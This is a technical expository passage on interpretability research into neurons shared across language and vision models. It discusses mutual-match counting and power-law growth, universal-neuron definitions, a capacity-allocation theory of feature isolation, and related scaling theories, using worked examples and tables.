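In the 2026 preprint, Dravid and colleagues extend the idea to language models. They run two models on the same text from the Pile, about 10 million tokens, and compare the activations of their feed-forward neurons. Model families divide text into tokens differently, so the 500th token in one model may not cover the same text as the 500th in the other. They therefore compare activations only at token boundaries that fall at the same byte of the text in both models.

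Suppose one model splits "JavaScript syntax" into "Java", "Script" and " syntax", while the other splits it into "JavaScript", " syn" and "tax". The only boundary they share inside the phrase comes after "JavaScript", so the phrase has two aligned positions. At the first position, each neuron in the first model gets the average of its activations on "Java" and "Script", while each neuron in the second model keeps its activation on "JavaScript".

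The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation between every neuron $u$ in one model and every neuron $v$ in the other, over all $N$ aligned positions:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{m_t^u-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{m_t^v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $m_t^u$ is the activation of $u$ at position $t$, and $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons' activations always rise and fall in proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Multiplying all of one neuron's activations by ten doesn't change the correlation, which is useful because two models may use different scales. The largest models have trillions of pairs to compare, and the whole matching run takes about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

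Finally, the procedure keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match. The following table shows invented correlations for models with four neurons each.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| A3 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| A4 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Along the rows, A1 is closest to B1, A2 and A3 are both closest to B2, and A4 is closest to B4. Down the columns, B1 is closest to A1, B2 and B3 are both closest to A2, and B4 is closest to A4. The mutual pairs are therefore A1 with B1, A2 with B2, and A4 with B4, so the models share three neurons.

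A3 and B2 have a correlation of 0.74 but don't count as a pair, because B2 correlates slightly more strongly with A2. A4 and B4 count as a pair even though their correlation is only 0.12, because each is the other's best match.

### How the count grows

Dravid and colleagues repeat this for pairs of increasingly large models, such as Pythia-160M with OPT-125M, then Pythia-410M with OPT-350M. The language models have roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters and about 40 thousand to 2 million neurons. The vision models have about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and about 40 thousand to 600 thousand neurons.

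Each vision pair consists of a model that generates pictures and one that encodes them, and both process the same 50,000 generated pictures. The generators are diffusion models, which usually turn noise into a picture over many steps. The 2023 method failed on diffusion models, possibly because each step mostly edits the previous step's result. The 2026 preprint uses versions that generate a picture in one step.

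To describe the growth, they fit a power law to the number of shared neurons $|\mathcal{R}|$:

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $c$ is a constant that depends on the families. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the number of shared neurons grows. If $\alpha$ were 1, this number would grow in proportion to the size of the network, and if $\alpha$ were 0, it would not grow at all. The fitted exponents are between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision models, and the fits have $R^2$ values near 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit).

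The language models cover a fiftyfold range in neurons, from 40 thousand to 2 million. At an exponent of 0.6, fifty times as many neurons give $50^{0.6} \approx 10.5$ times as many shared ones. The shared fraction therefore falls to $10.5/50$, or about a fifth of what it was. The result is fairly sensitive to the exponent:

| Exponent | Growth in shared neurons | Shared fraction, relative to the start |
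|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 31% |

For example, suppose that 4,000 of the 40,000 neurons in a small model are shared (the starting figure is invented). With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 2 million neurons would have about 41,800 shared ones. The larger model would have nearly 38,000 more shared neurons, but the shared fraction would fall from 10% to 2.1% because it would also have over 1.9 million more neurons that are not shared.

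The evidence for growth is stronger than the evidence for this formula. Each curve has only three to six points, and almost any quantity that grows smoothly will look fairly straight on a logarithmic plot with so few. The Pythia–GPT-2 curve has three, so a high $R^2$ there is weak evidence for the formula. But the exponent falls in a similar range for many combinations of families, so the growth is probably not an accident of one pair. The growth also continues under a stricter count, which requires a neuron to have a match in two other families instead of one.

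### Checks on the count

A larger model offers more candidates for matching, so it may produce more matches even if the neurons have nothing in common. In an $n \times n$ table of independent random numbers, the chance that a given entry is the largest in both its row and its column is $1/(2n-1)$. The table has $n^2$ entries, so it contains about $n/2$ mutual pairs on average. If the correlations between two models behaved like independent random numbers, the procedure would match about half of all neurons by chance.

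Two tests show that this doesn't happen. In the first, Dravid and colleagues apply the procedure to untrained networks, which still have their random initial parameters. They find very few matches, and the number doesn't grow systematically with network size.

The second test uses trained models but shuffles the positions for one of them, so the correlation compares one model's activation on one piece of text with the other model's activation on a different piece. Shuffling keeps each neuron's set of activation values but removes any real agreement. The procedure then finds only about 20 to 100 matches, again without the power-law growth. The number is probably so low because neurons within a model are correlated with each other, so a few of them become the closest match for many others.

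These tests make it very unlikely that the growth is due to chance. They don't show that each matched pair encodes the same feature, because two neurons that respond to mostly different things could still overlap enough to exceed the shuffled-text baseline.

The result might also depend on requiring each neuron to be the other's single closest match. A looser rule accepts a pair if each neuron is among the other's $k$ closest matches. In the invented table above, setting $k=2$ raises the number of pairs from three to six, because every combination of A2 and A3 with B2 and B3 now qualifies. On the two curves tested in the preprint, Pythia with OPT and the diffusion models with OpenCLIP, a larger $k$ also gives more pairs, but the exponent stays in a narrow range below 1.

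The amount of data also matters. Dravid and colleagues vary the sample from a thousand to 100 million tokens for Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and find that the set of shared neurons becomes more stable as the sample grows. They use 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and computation. This is enough for common features, but a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear only about ten times, so a match between two neurons for that feature would depend on very few examples. Such features are particularly important for the rarer-features account.

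A test on two encoding models suggests that generated images mostly give the same shared neurons as real ones. For every 100 shared neurons found with real images, generated images yield about 93, of which about 86 are the same. The overlap between the two sets (the neurons in both, divided by the neurons in either) is roughly 0.8.

The shared neurons are spread unevenly over many layers. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, they are more concentrated in the early layers. Early layers tend to respond to individual words, so a change in which layers the shared neurons come from could look like a change in the mix of features.

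### An exception: DINOv3

DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, one of the vision models that follow the trend. When Dravid and colleagues match DINOv3 with diffusion models, however, the number of shared neurons doesn't rise steadily with size. They suggest that the training method is responsible. DINOv3 adds constraints that encourage its intermediate representations to match statistics from earlier in training, which could change how the model distributes features over neurons.

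The explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require training DINOv3 models of several sizes without the constraints and checking whether the number of shared neurons then grew with size. Whatever the cause, DINOv3 shows that models can get larger without steadily gaining shared neurons. Most of these models did gain them with size, but a different training objective may be enough to prevent this.

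### A stricter definition

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, set a higher standard for a match but compared more similar models. For each of two sizes of GPT-2 and for Pythia-160M, they compared five versions that had the same architecture and training text and differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial parameters. They used 100 million tokens of the Pile for the comparisons.

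For each neuron $i$ in one model, they find the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models. They then subtract a baseline, which is the highest correlation that $i$ reaches when random mixtures of neurons replace the individual neurons of the other model. Averaging over the set $M$ of other models gives the excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j}\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

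Here $\rho$ is the correlation with individual neurons and $\bar{\rho}$ the correlation with the mixtures. The baseline is needed because the best-matching neuron is nothing special if a random mixture matches $i$ just as well. A neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though Gurnee and colleagues note that there is no principled threshold.

This definition selects different neurons from the invented table. If the baseline is 0.15 for every neuron, A1, A2 and A3 are universal, with excess correlations of 0.76, 0.63 and 0.59, but A4 is not. The mutual-match rule also selects three neurons in model A, but it includes A4 instead of A3. The stricter definition excludes weak matches, but it allows several neurons in one model to match the same neuron in the other.

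In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) are universal in this sense. The figure is 1.26% for Pythia-160M and 4.16% for GPT-2 small. These percentages are low for models that differ only in their random seed, and even fewer neurons would probably pass the same threshold between models from different families.

The three models also show no clear trend with size. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so 4.16% is about 1,530 universal neurons under this definition, more than the larger GPT-2 medium has. But Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons as GPT-2 small and only about 460 universal ones. If Pythia-160M is used as the small model instead, the count grows almost exactly in proportion to size. The trend therefore depends entirely on the choice of small model, and Pythia-160M also differs from the GPT-2 models in training text and settings. Gurnee and colleagues consider whether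 universal neurons become less common in larger models but leave the question open.

Their study is more useful for showing what shared neurons respond to in fairly small models. The most common type responds to a particular word or part of a word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, to the previous token (for example, whether it contains a comma), to a token's position in the text, or to grammatical properties such as negation and plurals. Most of these features are general, but some of the universal neurons respond to medical text, and others to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Models with well under a billion parameters therefore already have specialised shared neurons, so any shift towards them with scale must be a matter of degree.

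Gurnee and colleagues also found many near-duplicates, which are neurons in one model that respond to almost the same thing. GPT-2 medium has 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Very few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, which suggests they are not simply copies. They might respond to the same common feature but different rare ones, or they might be independent estimates of one feature that the model combines to reduce error.

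Near-duplicates make any count harder to interpret. If larger models have more of them, the number of shared neurons could increase without any new shared features. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues dealt with this by grouping neurons that responded alike within the generating model, which is why they reported concepts. The 2026 curves show counts of matched neurons without this grouping. Requiring mutual closest matches removes some duplicates, like A3 in the table, but ten near-duplicates in one model and ten in the other can still form several mutual pairs.

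### Shared neurons during training

The 2025 follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applies nearly the same definition to five versions of GPT-2 small at three points in training. It uses 5 million tokens and compares one version with each of the other four. The table shows the average percentage of universal neurons at three thresholds of excess correlation.

| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
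|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons are already present at 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training. At the 0.5 threshold, the percentage of neurons that are universal rises by about a sixth over the next 100,000 steps and by only 3% over the 100,000 after that. More than 80% of the neurons that are universal at one point remain so at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% do.

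If a smaller model lacks some of a larger model's shared neurons only because it needs more training, its count of shared neurons should still be rising late in training. In GPT-2 small the count has nearly levelled off, which suggests that more training on the same text wouldn't add many. But this is one small model, and the total could stay level while some features slowly replace others. The percentage of neurons counted as shared also depends heavily on the threshold, falling nearly fivefold in the table when the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

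The follow-up also tests whether universal neurons matter to the model's predictions by setting their outputs to zero and measuring how much the predicted probabilities for the next token change. Zeroing universal neurons changes the predictions substantially, while zeroing non-universal ones has little effect. The effect is by far the largest in the first layer. First-layer universal neurons might carry especially important information, but the effect might also be larger there because every later layer then receives input unlike anything it received in training.

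The comparison with non-universal neurons needs some caution. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* describes its main result in terms of removing all of them, which would be about 95% of the model's feed-forward neurons. It would be very surprising if that made almost no difference. The result is more believable if the comparison used a smaller sample, but its strength would then depend on how many neurons the sample contained and how the researchers chose them, which the paper doesn't explain.

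### What the definition includes and misses

The main weakness of the mutual-match rule is that it has no minimum correlation. None of the checks in the 2026 preprint adds one, so the published curves could combine strong and weak matches in proportions that change with model size. As an invented example, a small model might have 4,000 shared neurons and a large one 41,800. If 75% of the small model's matches had correlations above 0.5, but only 30% of the large model's did, the number of strong matches would still grow, from 3,000 to about 12,500, but with an exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.6.

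Dravid and colleagues find that shared neurons become more selective as models get larger, which is some indirect evidence against a growing number of poor matches. Requiring a minimum correlation for each match would settle the question more directly, and it would take little extra computation because the procedure already computes all the correlations.

Each point on a curve comes from models of about equal size, so the curves don't show whether the shared neurons of Pythia-160M correspond to those of Pythia-12B. The obvious experiment is to match neurons between these two models directly, taking the strength of each match into account.

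Counting shared neurons misses some features that two models have in common. Suppose that model A has 100 neurons, each for a different feature, and that model B represents the same 100 features by spreading each one evenly over 100 neurons. The two sets of neurons contain the same information, and a rotation would turn one set of activations into the other. But if the features are uncorrelated, every correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B is only 0.1 in size. The models share a subspace, meaning the set of all mixtures of those 100 neurons, without sharing any individual neurons.

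Dravid and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn against treating shared neurons as a complete account of what models have in common. Gurnee and colleagues take their low percentages as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a model does. In the example above, if a larger version of model B gave each of the 100 features its own neuron, the number of strong matches would rise from zero to 100, even though the model would contain no new information.

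### Why the counts fit all three accounts

As models grow, the number of shared neurons rises but their fraction of the network falls, because unshared neurons increase faster. This difference in growth has no bearing on what either group responds to, so it does not support the rarer-features account, in which the obvious features run out and the remaining shared neurons respond to unusual things.

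In the invented example, the nearly 38,000 additional shared neurons could be mostly general or mostly specialised, or each of the original 4,000 could have been replaced by ten or eleven narrower ones. The total is about 41,800 shared neurons out of 2 million in all three cases.

The exponent doesn't show whether the added neurons are general or specialised either. Dravid and colleagues derive a power law from a theory in which limited capacity goes first to the most important features, but a feature's importance doesn't determine how general it is. Splitting can also produce the same curve. If every shared neuron splits in two each time the network becomes 3.2 times larger, the exponent is $\log 2 / \log 3.2$, or about 0.6.

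The counts make the general-features account somewhat less plausible. The number of shared neurons grows about tenfold over the range of language models, with no sign of levelling off. If most of the added neurons are general, there must be very many general features that smaller models hadn't given their own neurons. Grammar alone seems unlikely to provide that many. Vocabulary might, since neurons for single words and parts of words were the most common type in GPT-2 medium, which has 50,257 tokens. A neuron for "however" would count as general because it would be useful in almost any kind of writing, but one for a Python keyword would not.

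## Why limited capacity would favour rarer features

The counts show that larger networks have more shared neurons, but not what those neurons respond to. Dravid and colleagues propose a mathematical model that predicts both. They assume that a network has limited capacity for clean neurons, which respond mostly to a single feature, and show that the most important features should get them first. A larger network should therefore have clean neurons for the same features as a smaller one, and for some less important features too. This supports the rarer-features account only if less important features also tend to be more specialised, which the model doesn't establish.

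The idea that features compete for capacity comes from studies of very small networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a network with two dimensions gives one to each of the two most important features and ignores the others when features are often active. When features are active less often, the network represents four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), as summarised in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), likewise found that important features get their own dimensions, while the others share dimensions or are ignored.

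### The premises

Suppose that a network has $N$ neurons and represents more than $N$ features, so some features can't have a neuron to themselves. Rank the features by importance, which is how much it helps the network's predictions to read the feature clearly. A feature might be important because it is common, or because it is very informative when it does occur. The model assumes that importance falls with rank $r$ as a power law:

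$$w_r = C r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

With $\beta = 2$, for example, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

Each feature $r$ has an isolation score $s_r$, based on the neuron most devoted to it. The score is the variance in that neuron's activation due to feature $r$, divided by the variance due to everything else (other features and some unavoidable noise). For example, the score is 3 if JavaScript accounts for 75% of the neuron's variance, and 99 if it accounts for 99%. A feature with a score of 0 may still be in the network, but only in superposition.

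The benefit of isolating a feature is $w_r \log(1+s_r)$. To derive this, Dravid and colleagues treat the neuron as a noisy reading of the feature. If the feature's value is normally distributed with variance 1, its remaining variance after the reading is $1/(1+s_r)$. The logarithm reflects diminishing returns, since raising the score $s_r$ from 0 to 1 halves this variance, but raising it from 100 to 101 reduces it by only about 1%.

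Finally, the scores of all features can add up to at most $\kappa N$, where $\kappa$ is a constant. The reason is that normalisation keeps the total variance of $N$ activations roughly proportional to $N$, and every neuron has some noise. The network therefore solves this problem:

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

### The optimal allocation

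At the optimum, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. Otherwise the network could do better by moving some of the budget from one feature to another. Setting the marginal benefit equal to a constant $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{C r^{-\beta}}{1+s_r} = \lambda$$

so $1+s_r$ falls with rank in proportion to $r^{-\beta}$. Let $r_0$ be the rank at which the score reaches zero. Then $\lambda = C r_0^{-\beta}$, and

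$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

with $s_r = 0$ for every feature after that. The budget determines $r_0$. Treating rank as continuous and adding up the scores gives

$$\int_1^{r_0} s_r\,dr = \frac{r_0^{\beta} - \beta r_0}{\beta-1} + 1 = \kappa N$$

In a large network the term $r_0^{\beta}$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$.

Dravid and colleagues assume that a feature produces a shared neuron when its score is at least a threshold $\tau$, because its neuron is then clean enough to match one in another network. Features up to rank $r_0/(1+\tau)^{1/\beta}$ meet this threshold, so the number of shared neurons also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Since $\beta$ is above 1, this number grows more slowly than the network does. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

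### A worked example

Let $\beta = 2$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau = 3$. The budget equation becomes $(r_0-1)^2 = N$, and features up to rank $r_0/2$ have shared neurons. A network with 10,000 neurons has $r_0 = 101$ and about 50 shared features. A network with 40,000 neurons has $r_0 = 201$ and about 100 shared features.

| Feature rank | Isolation at 10,000 neurons | Isolation at 40,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
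| 10 | 101 | 403 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 15.2 |
| 75 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 |

The first 50 features keep their neurons and become cleaner. The 50 additional shared features rank 51 to 100 in importance, below every feature that already had a shared neuron. The smaller network already represented these features, partly or almost wholly in superposition, and in the larger network they have their own neurons.

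The growth rate in this example is more informative than the totals, which depend on $\kappa$ and the method of calculation. With $\kappa = 100$ instead of 1, both networks would have about ten times as many shared features. Summing over whole ranks instead of integrating gives about 39 and 78 shared features instead of 50 and 100, but the number still doubles when the network becomes four times larger.

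### Cleaner shared neurons and a more mixed remainder

The same solution predicts that shared and unshared neurons will become less alike as the network grows, which Dravid and colleagues call the Neuron Polarization Effect. The average isolation of the shared features grows as $N^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$, doubling in the example from about 200 to about 400. Features below the threshold get very little of the budget, and their combined isolation per unshared neuron falls from about 0.005 to about 0.0025. The number of features the network represents grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, so the unshared neurons have to hold a large and growing set of features in superposition.

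The average is somewhat misleading, however, because a few of the most important features become extremely clean and raise it. The median shared feature is at about rank 25 in the smaller network and rank 50 in the larger one, but its isolation is about 15 in both. Each feature becomes cleaner with scale, but new features keep joining just above the threshold, and the two effects cancel out at the median.

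The model implies that the proportion of shared neurons above any fixed level of isolation doesn't change with network size. So it wouldn't fully explain a higher proportion of monosemantic neurons among the shared neurons of larger networks, which Dravid and colleagues report for vision models.

### What the simulation tests

Dravid and colleagues also simulate pairs of networks with budgets of 1,024 to 131,072 neurons, using six values of $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3. They solve the allocation problem to get the isolation scores. They then create an artificial neuron for each feature with a positive score and mix in just enough of other features and noise to give the neuron that score. The two networks receive the same feature values on 10,000 inputs, but the unwanted mixture is independent in each. Finally, they use the usual matching procedure to find shared neurons.

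In the simulation, the number of matches grows at close to the predicted rate of $N^{1/\beta}$, and the shared neurons become cleaner on average. But these results can't support the premises, because the predicted scores are built into the simulation. It tests whether matching by closest correlation recovers the features that should be clean according to the theory.

Even that test may be weaker than it looks, because the preprint doesn't mention any artificial neurons without a target feature. If the test included none, the number of candidates for matching would grow as $N^{1/\beta}$, and a procedure that matched a fixed fraction of them at random would produce the same exponent. A harder test would add the thousands of thoroughly mixed neurons that the theory predicts in a real network.

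The simulation shows that the premise of having more features than neurons matters less than it seems. Dravid and colleagues vary the number of features from half the number of neurons to 32 times as many, and the exponents stay within about 0.05 of the prediction. The theory only requires enough features that they don't run out before rank $r_0$.

### Importance and domain

The allocation model does not include domains, so labelling a feature "general" or "specialised" does not change the equations. The specialised share can rise with model size only if specialised features become more common further down the list.

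There is some reason to expect this, because a feature that is useful in only one domain can't be active more often than that domain appears. A mathematics feature, for example, can apply to at most 3.17% of tokens in the sample from the Pile. General features have no such limit, so they should dominate the top of the list. But the limit matters only near the top. If importance were equal to frequency, and frequencies fell as $r^{-2}$ and added up to 1, the feature at rank 5 would have a frequency of about 2.4%, so a mathematics feature could appear anywhere from there on. Whether specialised features become steadily more common further down depends on how many rare general features there are, which the model doesn't specify.

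The model also assumes that two matched networks learn from comparable text and so rank features in about the same way. For Pythia and GPT-2, this is doubtful for code, because GPT-2 was trained on so little of it. A JavaScript feature might rank high in one network and very low in the other, and it would have a shared neuron only if it were clean in both.

### One neuron for each feature

With a threshold above 1, a shared feature must account for more than half the variance of its neuron. Two features can't both do that, so each shared feature has a different neuron. The benefit depends only on the cleanest neuron for each feature, so a second neuron for the same feature would add no benefit. Real networks have such neurons, like the near-duplicates in GPT-2 medium, so the measured count may differ from the number of shared features in the theory.

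The model's assumptions also rule out splitting. Its list of features is the same for networks of every size, and a feature can only become more isolated as the network grows, so a broad feature can never lose its neuron to narrower ones. Putting both "code" and "JavaScript" on the list would violate the derivation's assumption that features are uncorrelated. If code made up 12% of tokens and JavaScript 1%, their correlation would be about 0.27. The model therefore can't be used as evidence against the splitting account.

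The threshold has a further consequence for the matching. If a feature has the same isolation $s$ in both networks, the correlation between its two neurons is

$$\frac{s}{1+s}$$

This correlation is 0.5 at a score of 1 and 0.75 at the threshold of 3 used in the example. The theory therefore covers only pairs with correlations above 0.5, while the real procedure accepts any mutual closest match, however weak. If many of the real matches have correlations below 0.5, the measured exponent describes a different set of neurons from the one in the theory.

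### No limit on a single neuron

The slow growth of the shared population depends on the assumption that the budget limits the total variance of all the neurons but not the variance of any one neuron. The best allocation is therefore very uneven. In the example, if we sum over whole ranks, the most important feature takes about 60% of the budget.

Suppose instead that no feature can have a score above 15, because a single neuron's activations can vary only so much. The most important features reach this limit, and the budget they can't use goes to less important features. The network with 10,000 neurons then has about 830 shared features, and the one with 40,000 has about 3,330. The number of shared features therefore grows in proportion to the number of neurons, which contradicts the measured exponents. Isolation also stops increasing for the features at the limit.

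Features still get their own neurons in order of importance, so a network could add less important features as it grows even if the explanation of the exponents were wrong.

### More skills or less interference

Other theories differ on what a larger network gains, and under the quantization hypothesis it gains additional skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) divide what a network knows into quanta, each a skill or piece of knowledge that the network has either learned or not. They assume that the network uses the $k$-th quantum with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ and that every quantum takes the same number of parameters. A network with twice as many parameters then learns twice as many quanta, starting with the most frequently used, and the reducible part of its loss is proportional to the number of parameters to the power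 $-\alpha$.

Their clearest evidence comes from an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network must decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits out of 100 is odd or even. Some subtasks appear much more often than others. As the network grows from 10 to 500 neurons, the average loss falls smoothly, but the loss on a single subtask tends to drop suddenly at a particular size. This drop generally happens at smaller sizes for the more common subtasks.

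The evidence from language is more tentative. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts well and grouped those that seem to depend on the same parameters. Many groups reflect a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size falls with rank roughly as a power law with an exponent of 1.24. They had expected 1.083, based on how the loss of Pythia models falls as the models get larger, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

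If importance is just frequency of use, then $\beta = \alpha + 1$, and these figures also predict how fast the number of shared neurons should grow. Two other estimates of $\alpha$ come from the Chinchilla family of language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses 0.35, while Huang and colleagues give 0.46.

| Basis of the estimate | $\beta$ | Exponent for shared neurons, $1/\beta$ |
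|---|---|---|
| Pythia loss, Michaud and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Sizes of token groups, Michaud and colleagues | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Chinchilla loss, Liu and colleagues | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| Chinchilla loss, Huang and colleagues | 1.46 | 0.68 |
| Counts of shared neurons, Dravid and colleagues | 1.4 to 2 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The Pythia figure is far from the measured counts, but the Chinchilla figures are close to or within their range. Much of the difference probably arises because the Chinchilla estimates subtract the loss that no model can remove, while the Pythia estimate includes it. So the two theories may be compatible, but no one has measured $\beta$ directly for these features.

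Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a network learns is discrete. On most tokens, performance improves at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. They attribute this to most predictions using several quanta, but they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that scaling might completely change what a network learns instead of adding to it. The splitting account would be one example of such a change. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law for subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel.

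*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that quanta often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory treats quanta as independent even though some skills build on others. A narrow skill may require a broad one first. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes such dependence as one of several rival explanations for the order in which networks learn skills. If this explanation is correct, networks would tend to learn general features before specialised ones even if both were equally frequent.

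Liu and colleagues argue that increasing the size of a large language model instead reduces interference between features it already represents. They trained small networks to reproduce inputs made of many features and controlled how much superposition the networks used. With little superposition, a network represents the most frequent features and ignores the rest, so a larger network represents more of them, much as in the quantization hypothesis. With strong superposition, even a small network represents every feature, but the vectors for different features overlap. The average squared overlap, and therefore the loss, is roughly inversely proportional to the vectors' dimension $m$.

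They found signs of the second pattern in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models, the same families that Dravid and colleagues compare, apart from the exact Qwen version. The squared overlaps between the models' output vectors for different tokens fall roughly as $1/m$, and the reducible loss falls as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. With little superposition, the exponent for the loss should be one less than the exponent for feature frequencies. Token frequencies have an exponent of about 1, so the loss would hardly improve with size.

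However, this evidence can't show whether larger models add features. Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature, and a model of any size has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. A model might represent all 50,000 tokens but not, say, a particular convention in legal citations. They also measured vectors, not feed-forward neurons.

The allocation model takes the idea of a ranked list from the quantization hypothesis, and it takes from Liu and colleagues the idea that a network represents many more features than it can isolate. In the quantization hypothesis, a smaller network lacks the rarer skills altogether, but in the allocation model it may still have the rarer features in superposition.

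### How training affects rare features

The allocation model describes the best arrangement of features but does not explain how training would reach it. Dravid and colleagues call deriving their results from training dynamics an important next step. Huang and colleagues provide part of that explanation, although they study tasks and the features needed for them rather than shared neurons.

In their simplified setting, training on common tasks can erase what a small network has learned about a rare one. Suppose the features of the common tasks have utilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01, and a feature of a rare task has a utility of 0.03. A network with room for four features learns the first four. It may pick up the rare feature briefly when the rare task appears, but further training on common tasks overwrites it. In a network with room for five, the rare feature only has to compete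 with the one at 0.01, so it stays.

To test this on language models, they trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to learn an arbitrary ordering of 100 tokens and say which of two came first. They varied how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples in every batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. These models did well on pairs they hadn't seen in training, so they weren't just memorising examples.

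The models also learned less when the examples came in larger groups with longer gaps between them, even though the total number was the same. The training updates show a likely reason. Updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that mattered for the task in the 20-million-parameter model (a cosine similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09), but the overlap was close to zero in the 1-billion-parameter model.

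These experiments are good evidence that larger models retain rare tasks better. They are weaker evidence about specialised features, because the artificial tasks were both rare and narrow. Learning the tokens' order didn't help elsewhere in the text. Huang and colleagues didn't test equally rare features that help a little in many domains, and these might behave differently.

Their theory also doesn't imply that most added features belong to rare tasks. In one of their simplified settings there are 32 tasks, the $k$-th most common task has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, and the $j$-th feature of each task contributes in proportion to $1/j^2$, so a feature's utility is proportional to $1/(kj^2)$. A network with room for 22 features has at least one for each of the 16 most common tasks. If it grows to 64 features, only 16 of the 42 it gains are for the 16 rarer tasks. The other 26 are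 for tasks the smaller network already had features for, including four for the most common task.

The theory of Huang and colleagues and the artificial task of Michaud and colleagues both leave out general features. In the theory, no two tasks share a feature, and in the artificial task, each subtask has its own rule. Neither setting can therefore show whether larger networks tend to learn specialised features rather than general ones.

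The theory of Huang and colleagues extends fairly easily to features that several tasks share, because a feature's total utility is the sum of its utilities in each task, weighted by that task's share of the data. A feature that contributes 0.1 to every task has a total utility of 0.1, while one that contributes 1 to a single task making up 1% of the data has a total utility of only 0.01. This is a good reason to expect small networks to learn strong general features first. But a general feature that contributes only 0.001 to each task ranks below the specialised one, so a larger network would add it later.

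## Selectivity and how it differs from specialisation

The capacity-allocation model predicts that, as networks grow, shared neurons become more selective on average, while the other neurons respond to a wider mix of things. Dravid and colleagues report both trends in language and vision models. These trends do not show whether shared neurons become more specialised, because a neuron can respond to very few things without being specific to one domain.

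*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) describes a neuron in OPT-66B, the OPT model with 66 billion parameters, that is active on "he", "him" and "himself", with or without capital letters, and on hardly anything else. The neuron is highly selective, but its feature is general, because these words appear in novels, court rulings, medical case reports and chat logs.

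A neuron can also be specialised without being very selective. One that responds to any program code is useful in only one domain, but thousands of different tokens activate it.

| What the neuron responds to | Selective? | Specialised? |
|---|---|---|
| "He", "him" and "himself" | Yes | No |
| The JavaScript keyword "const" | Yes | Yes |
| Any program code | Not very | Yes |
| Academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text | No | No |

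### Selectivity in language models

A language model predicts the next token by comparing its final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Dravid and colleagues estimate which tokens a neuron promotes by computing the cosine similarity between the neuron's output weights and each of these stored vectors. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, each neuron has $V$ similarities, $c_1, \ldots, c_V$.

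A neuron that promotes only a few tokens has a few large similarities and a great many close to zero. Excess kurtosis measures how strongly a set of numbers has this shape:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}(c_v-\bar{c})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}(c_v-\bar{c})^2\right)^2} - 3$$

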